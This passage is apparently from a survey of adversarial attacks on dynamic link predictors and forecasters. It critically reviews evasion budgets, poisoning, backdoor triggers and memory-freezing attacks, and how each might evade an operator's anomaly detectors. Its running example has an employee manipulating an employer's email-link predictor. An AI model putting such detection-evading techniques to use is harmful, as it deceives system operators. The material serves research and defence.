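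In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) push the forecast towards a chosen sequence of random noise, a goal that doesn't depend on the future. Their attacker has no access to the training data, the model's internals or the true values. It estimates a direction for the attack by adding a small random signal to the input and observing how the forecast changes. Changes of 2% of the data's mean value raised the squared error of a GPT-3.5-based forecaster on electricity data from 0.073 to 0.085, while random noise of the same size raised it to 0.077.

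Ana's goal is also of this kind, because her reward would be the drop in a single probability that she could read from each prediction.

### How many predictions an outsider can get

Whether 5,000 queries is a lot depends on what the operator lets people submit. Li and colleagues assume an interface that accepts any sequence of graphs and returns the predicted next graph. At one query per second, the 5,000 queries would take less than an hour and a half, but a limit on queries per user could make them take longer.

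Many predictors read the operator's own records and make one forecast per interval, so an attacker can't query them at will. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) points out that 1,000 queries to a weather model that forecasts every 12 hours would take about 500 days. If an employer predicts email links once a week, 5,000 queries would take 96 years, or almost 14 with daily predictions. The network would also change between predictions, so the attacking agent could never try two different edits on the same history.

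To calculate F1, an attacker also needs the predicted links of everyone in the network, but someone on a social platform typically sees only suggestions for their own account. This restriction matters less to an attacker with one target link. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a comparable situation on fixed graphs, where the attacker sees only the model's scores for the node under attack.

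*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* suggests two ways to attack weather models with so few queries. An attacker could look for one change to the data that works at many time steps, or could record the model's outputs over time and train a copy, called a surrogate, whose gradients the attacker can compute. Fan and colleagues' policy resembles the first because it carries over from old sequences to new ones, but the attacker still has to train it.

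Researchers who attack streams of timestamped edges often avoid querying the target model. Jeon (2025), in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, uses a surrogate model to find the nodes worth attacking, and *LoReTTA* needs only the training data.

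## Budgets tied to the network's own rate of change, 2022 to 2023

Every attack so far worked under a budget that did not depend on how much the network was already changing. Ten edits counted the same in a week when thousands of links came and went as in a week when nothing happened. Sharma and colleagues consider this the wrong limit for a dynamic network, because an attacker can make all ten edits in one snapshot. An operator can watch for such jumps by counting the entries that differ between two successive adjacency matrices (the Hamming distance) and raising an alarm when the count passes a threshold.

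Sharma and colleagues proposed an attack budget that depends on the network's own rate of change. They called this limit time-aware perturbation in a 2022 workshop version, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Discrete-Time Dynamic Graph Models*, and temporal dynamics-aware perturbation (TDAP) in the full 2023 paper.

### One limit per snapshot

Let A_t be the true snapshot and A′_t the edited one. At every step, the change-based budget requires

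$$\|A'_t-A_t\|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|A_t-A_{t-1}\|$$

The double bars count the entries that differ, and ε is a fraction the researcher chooses. The first snapshot has no predecessor, so in the experiments its budget equals the smallest budget of any later snapshot.

In the email example, an ε of 0.5 allows Ana one edit in each of the three weeks. Her original plan of two edits in week 3 requires an ε of 1.

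The formula counts changes over the whole network, but two remarks in the paper suggest that the experiments counted only changes at the target nodes. Sharma and colleagues equate a term based on the number of links with the average degree "for a targeted case". They also explain that attacks on randomly chosen authors in a co-author network achieved little because those authors had about ten links over ten snapshots, so the rule allowed few edits per snapshot. If the rule counted changes over the whole network, the number of allowed edits would not depend on the target's degree.

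The difference is large on Reddit, where a snapshot has about 36,000 links among 35,000 communities. If half of those links were replaced by new ones, 36,000 pairs would change across the network, and an ε of 0.02 would allow 720 edits, all to the links of the two communities under attack. An average community has only about two links per snapshot, so even if both communities replaced all of theirs, about eight pairs would change at the target nodes, and the same ε would not allow a single edit. The paper does not specify which count it uses, although the count at the target nodes fits the two remarks better.

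### A theorem about the average

Sharma and colleagues support the rule with a theorem, which they take to mean that the edits preserve the network's average rate of change. Let d_t be the number of links that change between snapshots t−1 and t, d′_t the same number in the edited history, and a bar the average over time. The theorem states that

$$|1-2\varepsilon|\,\bar d\;\le\;\bar d'\;\le\;2\varepsilon\,\bar d+\beta$$

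where β is twice the average number of links in a snapshot. The upper limit is very loose. The email network has four links a week, of which two change, so β is 8 and an ε of 0.5 gives an upper limit of ten changes a week. The network has only ten pairs.

A much tighter limit follows from the triangle inequality, by which the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes. With S_t = A′_t − A_t for the edits in snapshot t,

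$$A'_t-A'_{t-1}=(A_t-A_{t-1})+S_t-S_{t-1}$$

$$d'_t\;\le\;d_t+\|S_t\|+\|S_{t-1}\|\;\le\;d_t+\varepsilon d_t+\varepsilon d_{t-1}$$

Summed over all steps, each d_t appears once on its own and at most twice with the factor ε. (The small allowance for the first snapshot covers the one edit term left over.) Therefore

$$\bar d'\;\le\;(1+2\varepsilon)\,\bar d$$

For the email network, that is four changes a week instead of ten. The factor of 2 is there because one edit can cause two changes. If Ana adds a link only in week 2, it appears that week and disappears in week 3.

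The same reasoning gives a lower limit of (1 − 2ε) times the original average, which is useful when ε is below 1/2. Above 1/2, this limit is negative and rules nothing out. The theorem uses the absolute value, |1 − 2ε|, so its lower limit rises again once ε passes 1/2. At ε = 1, it would mean that no permitted set of edits can reduce the network's average rate of change.

The theorem is false. Suppose Ana emails Ben in odd weeks and Chloe in even weeks, and nobody else writes. Each week one link disappears and another appears, which makes two changes. Now Ana sends one extra message a week, to Chloe in odd weeks and to Ben in even weeks. Both links then exist every week, so the network stops changing. One edit per two changes is within the budget for any ε of at least 0.5. For ε = 0.9, the theorem implies an average of at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 changes a week, but there are none.

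The proof subtracts the size of the edits from the true change inside an absolute value, then mistakenly replaces the size of the edits with its upper limit. Subtracting a larger number makes the absolute value smaller only while the difference stays positive. For example, |5 − 4| is 1, but |5 − 9| is 4. The experiments use values of ε up to 0.9, and the lower limit fails in nearly half of that range.

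Even the corrected theorem limits only the average change, while the objection to a fixed total was about spikes. A fixed total also limits the average, because b edits add at most 2b changes to the whole history by the same inequality. But a fixed total doesn't limit the change at one step, so the inequality for d′_t above is the more useful guarantee.

This rule has a gap, because edits made at one step can add to the number of links that change at the next. Suppose ε is 0.5, and 100 links change in a busy week but only four change in the quiet week after it. The attacker may add 50 links in the busy week. If those links disappear in the quiet week, 54 links change then instead of four, which is the kind of spike the rule was meant to prevent. Limiting the difference between successive *edited* snapshots would close this gap.

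In other cases the rule forbids edits that an operator who counts changes between snapshots would not notice. If a network never changes, the rule allows no edits, even though an attacker could add the same link to every snapshot and the count would stay at zero.

Sharma and colleagues extend the theorem to embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for the nodes. They show that the edits can move the embeddings by at most an amount proportional to ε, the average rate of change and the size of the model's gradients. The paper gives no values for the gradients, though, and they may be very large in a model that is easy to attack, so an attacker can't use the result to work out how visible a given set of edits would be.

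### Searching within the limits

Temporal dynamics-aware projected gradient descent (TD-PGD), by Sharma and colleagues, is a white-box evasion attack that extends the method of Xu and colleagues from one fixed graph to a sequence of snapshots. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible edit in every snapshot, then alternates 50 times between updating these numbers along the gradient and projecting them back within the budget.

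The change-based budget enters at the projection, which handles each snapshot separately. Suppose one snapshot has four possible edits with the numbers

$$(0.9,\;0.6,\;0.4,\;0.1)$$

and an allowance of one edit. The numbers add up to 2, so the projection subtracts μ = 0.3 from each and replaces the negative result with zero:

$$(0.6,\;0.3,\;0.1,\;0)$$

These add up to 1. The projection finds the permitted point closest to the original, which here means dropping the weakest candidate entirely. Halving every number would also meet the allowance, but the result would be farther from the original.

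The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which μ must lie. In the example, the search starts between −0.9 and 0.9. The midpoint, 0, leaves a total of 2, which is too much. The next midpoint, 0.45, leaves 0.6, which is too little, and the one after that, 0.225, leaves 1.225, which is still too much. A few more steps bring μ as close to 0.3 as the attacker wants.

Now suppose another snapshot also has an allowance of one, and its two possible edits have the numbers 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5, so the projection does not change them. If the two snapshots shared a single budget of two edits, the projection would subtract 0.083 from all six numbers, leaving 1.67 edits in the first snapshot and 0.33 in the second. The separate limits stop the attack from concentrating its edits in one snapshot.

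To turn the fractions into whole edits, TD-PGD first tries the edits with the largest fractions in each snapshot, up to that snapshot's allowance, which guarantees at least one valid set. It then draws random sets, as Xu and colleagues did, and keeps the most damaging valid one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this rounding may miss better edits.

Sharma and colleagues start every number at 1 to give each edit an equal chance. This is a little odd because, taken literally, the first gradient is then computed on a history in which both endpoints of the target link have lost all their real neighbours and gained all the others. From the second round on, the projected numbers keep the edited history much closer to the real one.

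TD-PGD needs 50 gradient calculations regardless of the budget, while greedy TGA needs one per edit. On Reddit, TD-PGD took about half as long per target. Its weakness is memory use, because it stores a number for every possible edit. That is manageable when the attacker edits only the links of two nodes, but Sharma and colleagues say the method may not scale to attacks on a whole large network.

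### Three models on three networks

The tests cover three networks: emails among 167 people at a manufacturing company (data Chen and colleagues also used), messages among 1,900 students, and links among 35,000 Reddit communities. The email and message histories have 13 snapshots each, and the Reddit history has 20. The networks include no data about their nodes, so every node gets ten random numbers as features.

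GC-LSTM, EvolveGCN-O and the attention-based DySAT must each predict the last snapshot. The attacker has 200 targets, half real links and half absent ones, and for each target may add or delete only links attached to either endpoint. Sharma and colleagues repeat the experiment with three sets of targets.

The table gives the relative drop in ROC-AUC for ε = 0.5. The brackets give the approximate remaining score, calculated from each model's clean score.

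| Network | DySAT | EvolveGCN-O | GC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | 47% (0.39) | 92% (0.06) | 53% (0.38) |
| Student messages | 4% (0.91) | 96% (0.03) | 16% (0.81) |
| Reddit | 23% (0.73) | 79% (0.19) | 16% (0.79) |

All three models ranked the targets worse than chance on the company emails, but only EvolveGCN-O did on the other two networks. DySAT kept a score of about 0.91 on the student messages even though the attacker's edit budget was half the number of changes in the network. The models' scores before the attack don't predict these results. On the student messages, GC-LSTM and DySAT started at 0.97 and 0.95, while EvolveGCN-O started at 0.87 and lost nearly all of its score.

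EvolveGCN-O's performance dropped the most on every network. If the implementation follows the model's published equations, all of that damage came from edits to the latest snapshot, so an attacker with a fixed total budget would do best to use all of it there. This is the spike in edits that Sharma and colleagues warn about. Under their rule, only the budget for the latest snapshot matters against this model, and on the student messages that was enough to reverse the ranking almost completely.

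In every case except GC-LSTM on Reddit, TD-PGD did more damage than any of the other attacks, which were random edits, edits at the nodes with the most links, and a simplified, time-limited version of TGA. At best, it did about four times as much damage. On a large network with a large ε, TGA may have run out of time before using its full edit budget.

Later tests by Budi and Amagasa support these results. With a budget of 50 edits, TD-PGD lowered EvolveGCN-O's ROC-AUC on the company emails by about 54%, compared with 19% for TGA and 10% for random edits. On GC-LSTM, the drops were 16–17% for TD-PGD and 2% for TGA. Budi and Amagasa attacked all the links in the final snapshot together, so the order of the attacks can be compared with the table, but the size of the drops cannot.

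### When edits are final

Sharma and colleagues also tested TD-PGD in the online setting, where the attacker edits each snapshot before seeing the next and can't change those edits later. The change-based budget suits this setting because the allowance for snapshot t depends only on snapshots t and t−1, whereas the best way to divide a fixed total budget across snapshots depends on later ones the attacker hasn't seen.

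The links at the last step are still unknown, so online TD-PGD increases the model's error on the targets at the current step, on the assumption that this will also increase the error at the last step.

Sharma and colleagues justify their online attack with online gradient descent, which provably does almost as well as the best fixed choice made in hindsight if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). To apply this method, they rewrite the loss at the final step as a sum of losses at each step. That would work for a model that assigns a probability to the entire sequence of graphs, but a link predictor gives only the probability of the next links. Its loss is also not convex, so the online attack is better understood as a heuristic.

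As described, the algorithm also lets the attack at step t change the edits in every snapshot up to t, which conflicts with the condition that edits are final. Either the description is imprecise or the online attacker had more freedom than the definition allows.

Online TD-PGD usually beat random edits and edits at high-degree nodes, by up to five times on EvolveGCN-O with the student messages. There it came close to the offline attack, probably because, judging from the model's equations, an attacker who can't plan ahead loses little if only the latest snapshot affects the prediction. On the company emails, DySAT's performance drop stayed below 30% at every ε, compared with 47% under the offline attack at ε = 0.5. The online attack also did badly on GC-LSTM with Reddit. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these models had learned functions too far from convex.

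The online comparison omits TGA because TGA needs the loss at the final step. Online TD-PGD uses the loss at each step instead, but a greedy search could have used that loss too, so the online attack has only outperformed attacks that use no gradients.

An online attacker of this kind must still see a complete snapshot, and know how many links changed, before editing it. Ana, for example, would have to wait until Sunday night and then alter that week's emails. The attacker also needs the model itself, and Jeon objects that this limits the practical use of TD-PGD.

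### Would an operator notice?

Sharma and colleagues first consider an operator who counts changed links and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold B. They argue from the lower limit in their theorem that an attacker can pick an ε that avoids the alarm. A lower limit can't show that a number stays below a threshold, but the simple upper limit can. The average stays below B whenever

$$\varepsilon\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(\frac{B}{\bar d}-1\right)$$

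If the alarm goes off at 50% above the normal rate, an ε of 0.25 is safe only on average. The quiet week after a busy one is still a problem if the operator checks each snapshot, and the paper includes no experiment with a detector that counts links.

The experiments concern detectors that look at embeddings. One, based on the DynGEM method, measures how much the embeddings change from one snapshot to the next and flags large changes. Sharma and colleagues computed these changes for the clean and attacked histories and compared the two sets with a t-test, which checks whether their averages differ by more than chance would explain. They report a significant difference in 40 of the 117 combinations of three models, three networks and 13 values of ε, although the rows of their table add up to 41.

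The smallest ε with a significant difference was:

| Network | DySAT | EvolveGCN-O | GC-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company emails | none | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Student messages | none | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reddit | none | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The total of 40 out of 117 is low partly because a third of the cases are for DySAT, which never showed a difference, and many of the rest use a very small ε. For the two recurrent models at ε = 0.2 or above, 41 of 48 cases in the table were significant. At ε = 0.5, the value used for the drops reported earlier, the test separated clean from attacked histories in five of the six combinations of recurrent model and network, including all three for EvolveGCN-O, where the attack did the most damage. The strongest support for a hidden attack comes from DySAT on the company emails and Reddit, with drops of 47% and 23%.

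A detector could also catch edits that produce a non-significant result, because a t-test compares averages while a detector with a threshold reacts to single values. For example, if the embeddings of a clean history alternate between changes of 9 and 11, for ten changes in total, and an attack turns one of the 11s into a 20, the averages are 10 and 10.9. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.4, but a detector with a threshold of 15 would catch the attack immediately.

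The test also measures change over all the nodes together. On Reddit, the movement of two communities could easily go unnoticed among 35,000, but an operator could check the communities one by one.

The second detector, NetWalk, groups the embeddings of links into clusters and flags a link that lies far from every cluster. Sharma and colleagues imitated it with five clusters and compared clean and attacked histories, this time only on the company emails and the student messages. They found significant differences in only five cases, four for EvolveGCN-O on the company emails, at ε from 0.3 to 0.9, and one for DySAT on the same network at ε = 0.9. However, their table has no results above ε = 0.1 for EvolveGCN-O on the student messages, the combination with the largest drop.

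Both tests used embeddings from the model under attack. An operator who ran DynGEM or NetWalk as a separate system would have embeddings from a different model, which the attacker had not studied. The edits might be easier or harder to spot in those embeddings.

Sharma and colleagues introduce a measure called embedding variability. It measures how much an attack alters the gap between the largest and smallest change in the embeddings over time, as a fraction of the original gap. At ε = 0.5 the median was at most 0.25 on every model and network. For EvolveGCN-O on Reddit, however, one target in ten had a value above 1.23, so the gap more than doubled. The measure also misses some obvious changes, such as an attack that raises every change by the same amount and so leaves the gap the same.

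They acknowledge that their rule may not help against detectors based on how often nodes interact, since it limits only changes between neighbouring snapshots. All the attacks they checked for detectability obeyed the change-based budget, so they also never tested whether the same number of edits under a fixed total would have been easier to detect.

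## Poisoned training data and streams of timed edges, 2021 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far are evasion attacks. Research on poisoning the training data of dynamic link predictors began in 2021 with snapshots and has since moved to streams of timed edges, where many leading models keep a running memory of every node.

### A trigger from a generative network

*Dyn-Backdoor*, from the group that made the first attack on a dynamic link predictor, shows how to plant a backdoor in such a model. A trigger in the input then makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for the target link.

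A neural network called the generator drafts the trigger. It consists of an encoder, an LSTM and a decoder, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each node in each snapshot, which is enough to describe one node's links over the whole history. The attack inserts this draft into training histories and feeds them to a link predictor, which the paper calls the attack discriminator. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator learns to tell generated examples from real ones. Here it supplies an error and its gradients, and the generator learns to reduce

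$$L=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big[p(\hat S_i)-\hat T\big]^2+\frac{\beta}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big\|P(\hat S_i)-\hat G_i\big\|^2$$

Ŝ_i is a history that contains the trigger, p is the predicted probability of the target link, and T̂ is the prediction the attacker wants (0 to hide a link, 1 to invent one). P is the full matrix of predictions, and Ĝ_i is the next snapshot with the target link set to T̂. The second term, with β = 0.5, keeps the other predictions accurate so that the operator doesn't notice the attack.

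The draft trigger involves too many links to go unnoticed, so the attack ranks them by the absolute value of their gradients and keeps at most t × N × T, for N nodes and T snapshots. The fraction t is 0.05 for hiding a link and 0.03 for inventing one. The attack alternates between the generator and the predictor, producing several triggers, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

The attack then writes this trigger into 5% of the training sequences. If Ana wanted to hide her link with Dev, some of her employer's old records would show her links in the trigger pattern, followed by a week with no link between her and Dev. She would then have to reproduce the pattern in her real emails before the week in which she wants to hide the link.

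Inserting the trigger could take a lot of work. With t = 0.05, it may change about eight links per snapshot among the 167 people in the company email network, and about 100 per snapshot among the 2,029 people in the DNC emails. The average person in the DNC data sent or received 39 emails over the full 575 days.

*Dyn-Backdoor* defines attack success rate differently from the earlier papers. For each of 50 target links, it takes the test snapshots that a clean model predicts correctly and calculates the share in which the trigger causes a wrong prediction. It then averages these shares. The table gives the results on the company emails.

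| Predictor | Hiding a link | Inventing a link | Hiding a link, trigger built with DDNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDNE | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| DynAE (autoencoder) | 100% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| DynRNN (recurrent) | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| E-LSTM-D | 75.0% | 91.4% | 43.6% |
| DynAERNN (autoencoder and LSTM) | 63.4% | 72.6% | 26.9% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 90% therefore holds for three of the five models when the attacker wants to hide a link. The last column covers an attacker who doesn't know which model the operator uses. Triggers made with a different model usually failed against the two models that combine compression layers with an LSTM. The generator also doesn't always beat simpler methods. On the DNC emails, it hid links from DynRNN 45.5% of the time, while a trigger taken directly from the gradients at one point in training did so 97% of the time.

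None of the five predictors uses graph convolution, although the same group had built GC-LSTM. A trigger should enter GC-LSTM or DyGCN easily, since both use a node's links and those of its neighbours. EvolveGCN-O is a harder target because it would use only the part of the trigger in the latest snapshot.

### From snapshots to single events

In a stream of timed edges, each email is a separate event (u, v, t), such as (Ana, Dev, Tuesday 09:14). An attacker can therefore add or remove a single email at any moment.

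Models for such streams often keep a vector for each node, called its memory, which summarises the node's past events. The most common target in this research is the Temporal Graph Network (TGN), from 2020. When u and v interact at time t, TGN builds a message for u and updates u's memory s_u with a GRU:

$$m_u(t)=\big[s_u(t^-)\,\|\,s_v(t^-)\,\|\,\Phi(t-t_u^-)\,\|\,e_{uv}\big],\qquad s_u(t)=\mathrm{GRU}\big(s_u(t^-),\,m_u(t)\big)$$

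The double bars join vectors end to end, t⁻ is the moment just before the event, Φ encodes the time since u's last event, and e_uv holds any data about the event, such as the text of an edit. TGN updates v's memory in the same way. To score a possible link, it uses attention to combine each node's memory with information from its recent neighbours.

A false event therefore changes both nodes' memories, and each changed memory enters the messages of whoever interacts with that node next. The change lasts longer in less active nodes, because the GRU updates a memory at every event rather than once per snapshot. Ana could go through ten updates in a morning, while a rarely active colleague could take half a year.

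Papers on these models usually report mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each real event in the test data, the model ranks the true link against 100 random false ones, and the score is 1 divided by the rank of the true link, averaged over all events and multiplied by 100. A model that always ranks the true link first scores 100, one that always ranks it fourth scores 25, and random guessing scores about 5.

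### Adding the least likely links

*Spear and Shield*, published at AAAI in 2024, introduced T-SPEAR, a poisoning attack that only adds events. Four constraints are meant to keep them inconspicuous:

- The number of false events is at most a fraction p of the real ones. The main experiments use p = 0.3.
- Their times follow the distribution of the real events, so more of them fall in busy periods.
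- Both endpoints must appear among the 1,200 events just before the false one. On the Wikipedia data, a month of edits by 8,227 users to 1,000 pages, that is about six hours of activity.
- No node may receive more than a set number of false events at a time.

T-SPEAR works without access to the operator's model. The attacker trains a TGN on the same data, uses it to score pairs of recently active nodes, and adds the lowest-scoring pairs to the data as links. These are the least plausible links according to the TGN's scores, so adding them should distort what a new model learns about how the network evolves.

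T-SPEAR uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to choose pairs so that each node appears once and the total score is as low as possible. Just taking the pairs with the lowest individual scores would concentrate the false events on a few nodes. In the email example, the two least likely pairs for week 4 are Ben–Eva (0.05) and Ben–Chloe (0.10), which both involve Ben. T-SPEAR could choose Ben–Chloe and Ana–Eva instead. The attack processes the stream in batches of 600 real events and adds up to 180 false events to each.

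If one round of matching doesn't give enough pairs, the attack runs another. The limit per node therefore rises until the attacker can use the whole budget, so a bigger budget means a looser limit. An operator watching for sudden jumps in activity would instead base the threshold on what is normal for each node. The change-based budget of Sharma and colleagues at least starts from the network's normal behaviour.

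The table gives TGN's MRR with p = 0.3. The last column adds T-SHIELD, the paper's own defence.

| Network | Clean | Random false events | T-SPEAR | T-SPEAR, with T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 80.5 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Online course (MOOC) | 61.8 | 55.4 | 48.2 | 53.9 |
| Student messages | 44.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| Bitcoin trust ratings | 48.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 | – |

Across the four networks and four models, T-SPEAR caused an average relative drop of 18.9%, compared with 14.7% for random events under the same constraints, so most of the damage came from the number of false events. At p = 0.3, the Wikipedia data would contain 47,000 invented edits, each attributed to a real, recently active user because of the third constraint. Adding them would require write access to the log, which an ordinary editor doesn't have.

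*Spear and Shield* injected T-SPEAR's false events into the validation and test periods as well as the training data, so the attack isn't purely poisoning. A model with memory processes the later events before it makes its predictions, so part of the measured drop comes from evasion. *LoReTTA* later repeated the test with only the training data poisoned, and T-SPEAR did no better on TGN than random insertion. Both left an MRR of 69.8 on Wikipedia and 30.9 on the student messages.

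### Filtering them out again

T-SHIELD defends against the attack by reversing its selection rule. While TGN trains, T-SHIELD uses the model's own link scorer to score every event in the data and discards those below a threshold. Because an untrained scorer is unreliable, the threshold starts low and rises during training, from 0.6 to 0.9 on Wikipedia and from 0.4 to 0.6 on the student messages. T-SHIELD also penalises abrupt changes in a node's embedding between consecutive events.

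On Wikipedia, T-SHIELD recovered 16 of the 20 points lost to T-SPEAR. On the course data it recovered about six of 14, and on the student messages it ended slightly above the clean score. The average gain over an undefended TGN was 11.2% across three networks and three budgets, and filtering alone gave 11.0%. The smoothing penalty probably added so little because its weight, e^{−0.01Δt}, shrinks quickly as the time between events grows. If Δt is in seconds, as the timestamps are, the weight falls below 1% after eight minutes.

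These tests favour the defender in two ways. The paper tuned the thresholds on data poisoned by the same two attacks that it then tested. T-SPEAR also picks the events that a TGN scores lowest, which a filter that discards low-scoring events is likely to catch. In the student messages, T-SHIELD separated random false events from real ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.62 for T-SPEAR's events. An attacker who knew about the filter could choose pairs that score just above the threshold.

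### Removing what matters and replacing it

*LoReTTA*, published at AAAI in 2026, doesn't train a model at all. It first deletes influential events, then inserts a false one for each.

It gives 16 rules for finding influential events. Some score each event by the position of its endpoints in the network so far, such as their number of links. Others delete events from the moments when temporal PageRank scores change the most across all nodes. Temporal PageRank is a measure of a node's importance that counts only paths whose events follow one another in time.

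The replacements must satisfy constraints like T-SPEAR's. They must also join two nodes that have never interacted, and every node should keep about as many links as it had. In week 3 of the email example, the attacker could delete Ana–Ben and Chloe–Eva and insert Ana–Eva and Ben–Chloe. Neither new pair has been in touch, and all five people keep the same number of links, so the swap would pass Nettack's test.

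That swap takes four edits, so it matters how the budget counts them. *LoReTTA* limits deletions and insertions together to a fraction p of the events, but the method as described deletes that many events and then inserts the same number. With p = 0.3 on the Wikipedia training data, this comes to about 33,000 deletions and 33,000 insertions, twice the stated limit.

All attacks in the next table poison only the training data, with p = 0.3. The scores are TGN's MRR. The removal-only attack deletes events between poorly connected nodes.

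| Network | Clean | Random insertion | T-SPEAR | Removal only | LoReTTA, random deletions | LoReTTA, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits | 80.5 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 50.5 | 62.1 | 54.1 |
| Student messages | 44.2 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Online course (MOOC) | 61.8 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 29.1 | 19.8 |
| Enron emails | 27.9 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 47.6 | 27.5 | 12.3 |

The choice of deletions hardly mattered on the student messages, where replacing random events did almost as much damage as replacing carefully chosen ones, but it mattered a lot on Enron. On Wikipedia, deleting events without adding any worked best. The last column also assumes that the attacker knows which rule to use, and an attacker who never sees the victim's scores has no obvious way to tell in advance. Ranking events by their endpoints' links was the best choice on Enron, but on Wikipedia it left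 TGN with 66.2.

The paper's headline figure, an average degradation of 29.47%, is the mean of the largest drops on the four networks (42.0, 31.5, 28.8 and 15.6). At least three of these are point drops in TGN's score under the rule that worked best on that network. When the rule that compares PageRank scores by cosine distance is used throughout, scores fall by about 20 points on average across all the models tested, a relative drop of a little over 40%.

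Comparing the attacks with one another is safer than comparing any of them with the clean model. For three networks, the clean scores match those in *Spear and Shield* down to the standard deviations, so they were probably copied from that paper's experiments. Random insertion into the training data alone appears to halve TGN's score on the course data, whereas the same attack on all the data lowered it by only six points. This may be due to a mismatch between poisoned training data and clean test data, or to a difference between the two experimental set-ups. On Enron, deleting 30% of the training events seems to have raised TGN's score from 27.9 to 47.6, and the paper doesn't explain why.

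T-SHIELD lowered TGN's MRR on the poisoned Wikipedia data further, to about 10, not far above guessing. *LoReTTA* reports that only about 30% of the events that such filters discarded were false. Since the attack had replaced 30% of the events, discarding events at random would have worked about as well.

*LoReTTA* also describes the attack as undetectable by four anomaly detectors, because none of them reached both a precision and a recall above 0.7. That is a demanding standard for a detector. On Wikipedia, F-FADE found between 15% and 30% of the false events with a precision of 1.00. An operator could delete the events it flagged and lose almost no real ones and, more usefully, would know that someone had tampered with the log. On the student messages, AnoEdge-G caught 84% of the false events under one rule, at a precision of 0.65.

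### A few key nodes

The High-Impact Attack by Jeon, from 2025, also combines deletions and insertions, but it concentrates them on selected nodes and uses a TGN of its own to choose the events. Each node v gets a score:

$$\mathrm{Impact}(v)=0.5\,\Delta d_v+0.3\,C_B(v)+0.2\,d_v^{\text{intra}}$$

Δd_v is how fast the node's number of links is growing, C_B(v) is its betweenness, and the last term is the number of links it has within its own community. The attack assigns 60% of its budget to growing nodes and 40% to nodes that bridge communities. Around these nodes, it deletes events that its TGN scores in the most likely 15% of real events, and it inserts pairs that score lower than 90% of random unlinked pairs.

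The three quantities have very different scales. Betweenness, as Jeon defines it, can run into the millions in a network of 9,000 nodes, while a node's recent growth might be five or ten links. Unless the code rescales the quantities, the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are a poor guide to how much each one affects the score.

With a budget of 30% of the events, the attack lowered TGN's MRR on Wikipedia from 80.5 to 46.3. The average relative drop it caused over five networks and four models was 35.55% (the abstract gives this as a maximum), compared with 23.70% for T-SPEAR. Choosing key nodes helped on Wikipedia, where the same attack on random nodes left an MRR of 55.9. The split between growing and bridging nodes mattered much less, as using the whole budget on growing nodes gave 46.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. On LastFM, a record of what people listened to, choosing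 nodes by degree was more effective than the full method, lowering MRR to 16.2 rather than 18.6.

The comparison with T-SPEAR isn't reliable. Many of the figures for rival attacks are identical to those in *Spear and Shield*, which put false events in the test data as well as the training data, whereas the High-Impact Attack poisoned only the training data. Jeon's figures for the model JODIE on Reddit also match, attack by attack, the *Spear and Shield* figures for JODIE on the online course, so at least one row seems to be in the wrong place.

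The budget is also much larger than one would expect from an attack that emphasizes a few key nodes. The Reddit data has 672,000 events, and a budget of 30% of the training portion allows about 141,000 edits.

### Freezing a node's memory

*MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model already in use rather than on its training data. The attacker knows the model's parameters and can add fake nodes or links, but has to act as events unfold and sees the network only up to the moment of the attack.

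Under these conditions, later events dilute a misleading event, and the attacker can't design it around nodes that join afterwards. Dai and colleagues therefore tried to stop memories from changing instead of producing particular wrong predictions. When they held all the memories in TGN and JODIE at zero, accuracy on Wikipedia fell considerably over time.

Freezing the memory of a single node doesn't work, because messages from its neighbours soon change it. In TGN, a message to u contains the memory of its partner v. If u and v hold the same memory, and the GRU maps that memory almost onto itself, each new event between them leaves both nearly unchanged. When Dai and colleagues gave groups of three connected TGN nodes the same memory, the memories quickly settled into a stable state and stayed there. The stable states of different nodes were also similar, so one fake message can push several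 nodes towards similar memories.

The attack selects a root node u and two of its neighbours, and shapes fake events to minimise

$$L_u=\sum_{k}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}\big(s_k^{*},s_k^{+}\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(s_u^{+},s_k^{+}\big)\Big]$$

where k runs over the two neighbours, s⁺ is a memory after the update, s* is the neighbour's stable state, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term moves the neighbours towards their stable states, and the second makes the root match them. The attack also simulates future contacts and rewards fake events that would draw those contacts' memories into a similar state. If it worked on Dev, a new colleague who started writing to Dev would gradually freeze too.

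Dai and colleagues report that the damage persisted on several datasets and models, even with defences, whereas earlier attacks on graph networks mostly lowered accuracy right after the attack. The attacker, like any outsider, does not know the future, but is also assumed to have access to the model's parameters, which an outsider would not normally have. They cite published models, insiders and techniques for copying a model through its predictions as possible ways to get that access.

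### What should hold for snapshot models

DySAT, which uses attention instead of a per-node memory, gives the best evidence of how these attacks carry over to snapshot-based models. T-SPEAR, LoReTTA and the High-Impact Attack were all tested on it. The High-Impact Attack caused an average relative drop of 31% for DySAT, compared with 35% for TGN, 36% for TGAT, which also has no memory, and 40% for JODIE. Under LoReTTA's cosine rule, DySAT lost 27% on Wikipedia, 67% on the student messages and 30% on Enron, while TGN lost 33%, 65% and 27%. Deleting important events and replacing them seems to do damage whether or not a model has memory, so it should also harm models such as GC-LSTM, although none of these papers tested one.

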